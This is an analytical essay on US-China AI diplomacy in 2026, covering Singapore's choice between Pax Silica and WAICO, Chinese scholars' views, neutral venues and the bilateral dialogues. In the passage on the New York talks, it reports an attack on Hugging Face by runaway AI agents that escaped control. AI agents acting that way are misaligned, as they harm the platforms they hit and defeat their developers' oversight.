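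Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, and China has invited it to join WAICO. On 9 September 2026, two members of parliament asked how the government would position itself between the two. In a reply published by the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026), the minister confirmed the invitation and said Singapore would consider it alongside its wider engagement with China and other AI initiatives. The minister added that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no position on either body.

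Most of the reply described other channels. Singapore had started a digital programme within the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 UN members. The minister had joined a commission on AI set up by the International Telecommunication Union, with members from the United States and China. Singapore also has a Cyber Dialogue with Washington and a Digital Policy Dialogue with Beijing. The minister considered comparing such initiatives one to one "less meaningful" than looking at Singapore's overall relationship with each partner.

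This is a coherent policy for a small trading state, but it depends on both powers tolerating it. In August, CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) reported on a draft American letter to members of Pax Silica. In the draft, Washington called signing the coalition's declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". The letter would go to more than a dozen countries and warn them that joining China's framework would mean exclusion from Pax Silica, according to yam News' *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), which cites Reuters.

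At that point, Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups. If Washington carries out the threat against Kazakhstan, Singapore will learn what consequences it would face for joining WAICO. The coalition has continued to develop. In November, Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that ten partners had agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour.

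Analysts quoted by yam News also see advantages in joining WAICO. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, argued that membership could give Singapore more influence over AI standards if WAICO proved substantive and independent. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy thought membership could give Singapore access to technology it cannot develop at home and reduce its dependence on the United States. The risks are American technology sanctions and more difficult cooperation with US-aligned partners.

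Singapore does not appear to have announced a decision since September. Nor is there any sign that it is WAICO's unnamed 38th signatory.

Most of its neighbours have instead signed the WAICO agreement. Five ASEAN members signed at its founding, while only Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica, according to yam News. Brunei and Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar at Nanyang Technological University, said that the major powers had put pressure on the region before but were now "much more prepared to do so publicly" (NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026)). Public pressure makes it harder for a government to join one group quietly and reassure the other power in private.

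These memberships damage Singapore's claim to neutrality more in some roles than in others. A host needs secure rooms and a willingness to issue visas to both delegations, and Singapore can provide these whatever agreements it signs. If Singapore were the convenor, Beijing might suspect it of leaving American export controls off the agenda. The problem is greatest for a broker, because either side could wonder whether Singapore was softening a proposal to avoid punishment by the other.

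Even a broker does not have to be strictly neutral, however. Qatar mediated between the United States and the Taliban while it housed a large American air base. A state close to one side may be able to win concessions from that side that a distant state could not. Joining both groups might make Singapore more credible to Beijing, but Singapore would then lose its place in Pax Silica if the United States imposed the rule it has threatened.

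### What Chinese scholars want

Several Chinese scholars published their views on AI diplomacy in May 2026, around the time of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, when the two governments agreed to resume official talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China, summarises four of these contributions. It cautions that these views help shape the debate in China but are not official policy.

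Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, wrote on 14 May that when either China or the US seeks safety through technological advantage, both become less secure. She wants reciprocal exchanges on accident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She says China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She would limit the exchanges to high-risk subjects, so that security does not become an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. She rejects a closed club of a few technological powers and insists on including the Global South.

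In an essay of 13 May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a foreign policy think tank, argued that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It said that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries towards effective governance. This is hard to reconcile with Cai's objection to a closed club, unless the two powers start the process and then open it to everyone else.

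Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) proposed something like that sequence on 11 and 12 May. China and the United States already agree that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Sun would extend this understanding to Britain, France and Russia and bring it into UN and other multilateral frameworks, while China and the United States work out more detailed rules for assessing risks. He wants mutually acceptable red lines because he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The nuclear powers' votes on resolution 80/23 suggest that winning wider support at the UN would be difficult, and that China's own government might need persuading.

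Xiao Qian, deputy director of the same Tsinghua centre, also doubts that a sweeping agreement is possible. On 12 May she recommended "narrow, issue-specific areas" in which the two countries clearly share a risk. Her examples include technical exchanges on evaluating models, exercises simulating accidents, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. She worries that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

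As summarised in the newsletter, none of the four assesses Singapore, Switzerland or another neutral state as a convenor or broker, so any conclusions about brokers are inferred from their arguments. Cai's demand for reciprocity leaves room for a neutral state to draft evaluation rules with both sides, but she would probably object if it merely passed on American standards. CICIR's position leaves third countries less to do, although two governments that intend to lead may still need help breaking a deadlock. Xiao's narrow subjects seem easiest for an outsider to help with, because a small technical disagreement is easier to mediate than a dispute over the whole relationship.

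Lin Minwang of Fudan University came closer to assessing a particular convenor when he commented on India's invitation to the New Delhi summit. *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (Global Times, 2025) presents the invitation as part of an Indian effort to balance between the technological powers. On this view, a convenor has its own interests, and China can recognise them and still accept the invitation, as it did.

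### Why neutral venues can still help

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published by Foreign Policy in August 2026, Xiao wrote that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to talk to each other. She argued that "safe venues", including meetings in third countries, "remain essential" for frank technical exchange, because researchers need to disagree openly without fearing that attending will harm their employer or make their next trip abroad harder.

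Xiao mentions virtual platforms as an alternative to such meetings. She evidently wants a third country to protect the participants, which a host can do without mediating. Her argument supports meeting in Singapore or Switzerland but leaves open whether either should broker an agreement.

Much of this exchange takes place in Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and companies. Serving officials also take part in Track 1.5 dialogues. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, argued that such meetings allow more flexible discussion of sensitive questions than official talks do. But they found that most participants in Track 2 dialogues on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few scientists or people from industry, so the discussions could easily become another argument about geopolitics. They wanted more technical experts,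 who could work on safety benchmarks and testing protocols.

Third-country forums can bring in those experts even when governments disagree. China did not adopt the Seoul ministerial statement in 2024, but the Chinese company Tencent and Brian Tse, head of the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, attended the ministers' sessions. In New Delhi, a Tsinghua researcher took part in a dialogue on frontier safety that the American think tank the Brookings Institution co-organised. Such contacts also matter when official talks stop, as they did for two years after May 2024.

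Experts also need a shared vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese and an American expert may agree to discuss AI *anquan* while one is thinking of accidents and the other of espionage. CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast with two Chinese academics and a researcher from Alibaba, has one segment on shared terminology and another on the experience companies can contribute. Experts can settle definitions and compare test methods without waiting for their governments to agree on chips or sanctions.

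The podcast also addresses the objection that Track 2 is "merely talking", which Xiao's own article gives some support. She wrote that experts already discuss many of the technical issues and that the main obstacles are political. She wants more systematic channels between technical experts and policymakers, because much of the knowledge about frontier risks is held by companies, universities and safety researchers, while the authority to act on it lies with governments. Without such channels, a testing method that Chinese and American researchers agree on in Singapore may never reach anyone who can require its use.

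## Direct talks between Beijing and Washington

China has talked directly to the United States about the risks that the two leading AI powers pose to each other. Xi and President Joe Biden first agreed to start formal government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, a month after Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear.

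### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch.

The two governments seem to have wanted different things from the meeting, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China put its Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge, with support from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator. It apparently saw the talks as another way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI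 risks. Delegations like these could hardly settle technical questions such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

Brookings describes the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, but the governments' accounts, as Geopolitechs summarises them, were broader. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI sector. Both sides called the talks constructive and said they wanted to continue, but the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules, and there was no second round for more than two years.

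In November 2024, Biden and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, and the White House announced that they had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the one concrete result on AI from the Biden years. The statement provides no way to check whether either side follows the principle. It is unclear how much the Geneva meeting contributed to the statement.

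Switzerland seems to have acted only as host. Geopolitechs describes both delegations and both governments' accounts without mentioning a Swiss official, and the two sides issued no joint text that a mediator might have helped draft. Swiss diplomats may have helped in private, but the public record would not show it.

### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in reviving the talks. That changed in 2026, when he and Xi met three times between May and November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of AI on the American side. The two governments have not always announced the same things:

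| Point | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May: start a government dialogue on AI | Foreign Ministry announced it | Bessent said talks would start; not in the White House fact sheet |
| New York, 20 September: first talks on AI | Commerce Ministry confirmed them | Bessent confirmed them |
| Washington, September: continue the dialogue, with another round by the end of November | Confirmed | Confirmed |
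| Washington, September: open a channel for AI incidents | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Washington, September: call AI "super intelligence" | Xinhua kept to "AI" | White House announced it |
| Shenzhen, 19 November: keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for human control of AI in general | Bessent announced it |

The American commitment was at first fairly weak. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced the dialogue on 19 May, four days after Trump's visit ended, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that these were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC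 that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

By July, the press expected talks in September. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

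The talks took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led them. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the words of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The delegations were better matched than in Geneva, since He and Bessent each manage their country's economic relations with the other. But neither specializes in AI safety, and the agenda also included tariffs.

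Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). He wanted protocols for the main risks, including AI agents that escape control. He also insisted that developers take responsibility for such agents, and he blamed OpenAI's management for an attack by runaway agents on Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform.

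Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The day after it ended, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House announced the same two items and added that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. The new name does not seem to change the subject of the talks.

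The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but the two governments have published little about how it would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, for which a 1963 agreement specified the cable route, a radio backup and the equipment at each end.

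Even with better equipment, a government might hesitate to send a warning over the AI channel, because it may have to tell its main rival about a dangerous flaw in one of its own companies' models. If it waited until the damage was obvious, the warning would be much less useful. The two governments would be less tempted to wait if they agreed in advance on what requires an alert.

### Shenzhen and the plans for Miami

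Bessent said on 10 November that the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Xi asked for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump listed farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for more cooperation. Both remarks come from the Xinhua report edited by Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, which mentions no new arrangement on AI.

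The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in the same sentence Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A drone that selects a single target might break the broader rule but not the narrower one. Xi called for human control only in general terms, so it is unclear which version China accepts, if either. Because China and the United States had both declined to endorse the declaration on military AI in A Coruña in February, a written text would be stronger evidence of a commitment than an interview.

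It is unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place. The Xinhua report does not mention it. Bessent's remarks after the summit, as AsiaOne reported them, cover what the leaders agreed but mention neither a meeting of the dialogue nor an exchange of testing methods. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the round.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The known business is mostly trade, as they still have to complete a set of tariff cuts and decide what happens to a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Neither AsiaOne nor Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, mentions a planned agreement on AI. Sources cited by Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, said the United States had trimmed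 the G20's agenda and treated Miami as a backdrop for the two leaders. As in Lima and Shenzhen, the multilateral summit would mainly be an occasion for bilateral talks.

### Trump's objection to global rules

At the APEC leaders' meeting, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's request for coordination on safety.

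Xi and Trump were partly talking about different things. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination between China and the United States, which Trump's Treasury Secretary also wanted. The two leaders disagree about the shared rules and technical standards for all countries that Xi had called for in Shanghai in July. The American position is consistent with the US vote against the UN's Scientific Panel in February. Trump has been hesitant even about bilateral measures, saying in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

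China's use of direct talks is weak evidence that it prefers them to the UN, because it can discuss how to test models or report accidents with the American government only in a format that Washington accepts. But the Geneva talks took place under Biden, whose administration had sponsored the first UN resolution on AI, so American hostility to the UN cannot fully explain why the two countries talk directly. There are also some subjects, such as nuclear command, that neither power would readily discuss with 191 other governments.

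### Is a group of two exclusive?

On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue with the United States would suffice as a framework for global AI governance. He replied that China supported the UN as the main channel. He also called bilateral exchanges an "important pathway towards AI for good and for all", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On this account, the UN works on rules for everyone, while the two countries with the most advanced AI industries try to avoid accidents and misunderstandings between themselves, which also benefits other countries.

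China can defend what it has agreed to so far, even though a group of two excludes every other country. The Global AI Governance Initiative condemns exclusive groups only when they obstruct others, and a warning line does not obstruct anyone.

That defence would be harder to make if the dialogue defined a frontier model, as Triolo expected it to. The definition would formally apply only to China and the United States, but companies and regulators elsewhere might find it hard to ignore. A flaw in a Chinese model that anyone can download could also do as much harm in Brazil or Kenya as in the United States, but the incident channel, as announced, would alert only Washington.

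China could address much of this objection by sharing alerts that contain no military or commercial secrets, or by reporting on the bilateral talks at the next UN Global Dialogue, but Guo's answer did not include an offer to do either.

### Would a broker still be useful?

None of the accounts of the 2026 talks mentions a third country that carried proposals or helped with the wording. The two governments met in each other's cities, so they did not need a third country to host them. Experts outside government may have had more influence than third countries, because think tanks and universities were already running a network of informal dialogues before the September summit (Ruwitch, 2026, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*).

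China and the United States can reach modest agreements on AI without a broker. These agreements need the least help because each government can promise to meet again, or to send a warning, without giving up anything it values. A broker might be more useful on harder questions, such as what counts as a serious incident or how one side could trust the other's safety tests.

Direct talks are also easy to stop. China cancelled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, it suspended arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi again warned Trump to avoid "major setbacks" over Taiwan. The September talks were part of the trade consultations, so a collapse of the tariff truce could also interrupt them.

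There is some evidence that the current arrangement is sturdier than that. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi met Trump anyway. Bessent also said AI competition would not affect the understanding on military decisions. Still, the three summits came during an unusually warm period, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) call the détente fragile.

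A broker might not keep talks going in a crisis. When China suspends a dialogue to show its anger, continuing the same discussion through Singapore or Switzerland would weaken the message. During the long gap after Geneva, Biden and Xi agreed on the nuclear statement with no reported help from a third state.

A more limited role seems realistic for a neutral government, which could relay urgent warnings if one side stopped answering the direct line, much as Switzerland has long passed messages between Washington and Tehran. Both powers would probably have to agree to this while relations were still good, and neither has publicly proposed it.
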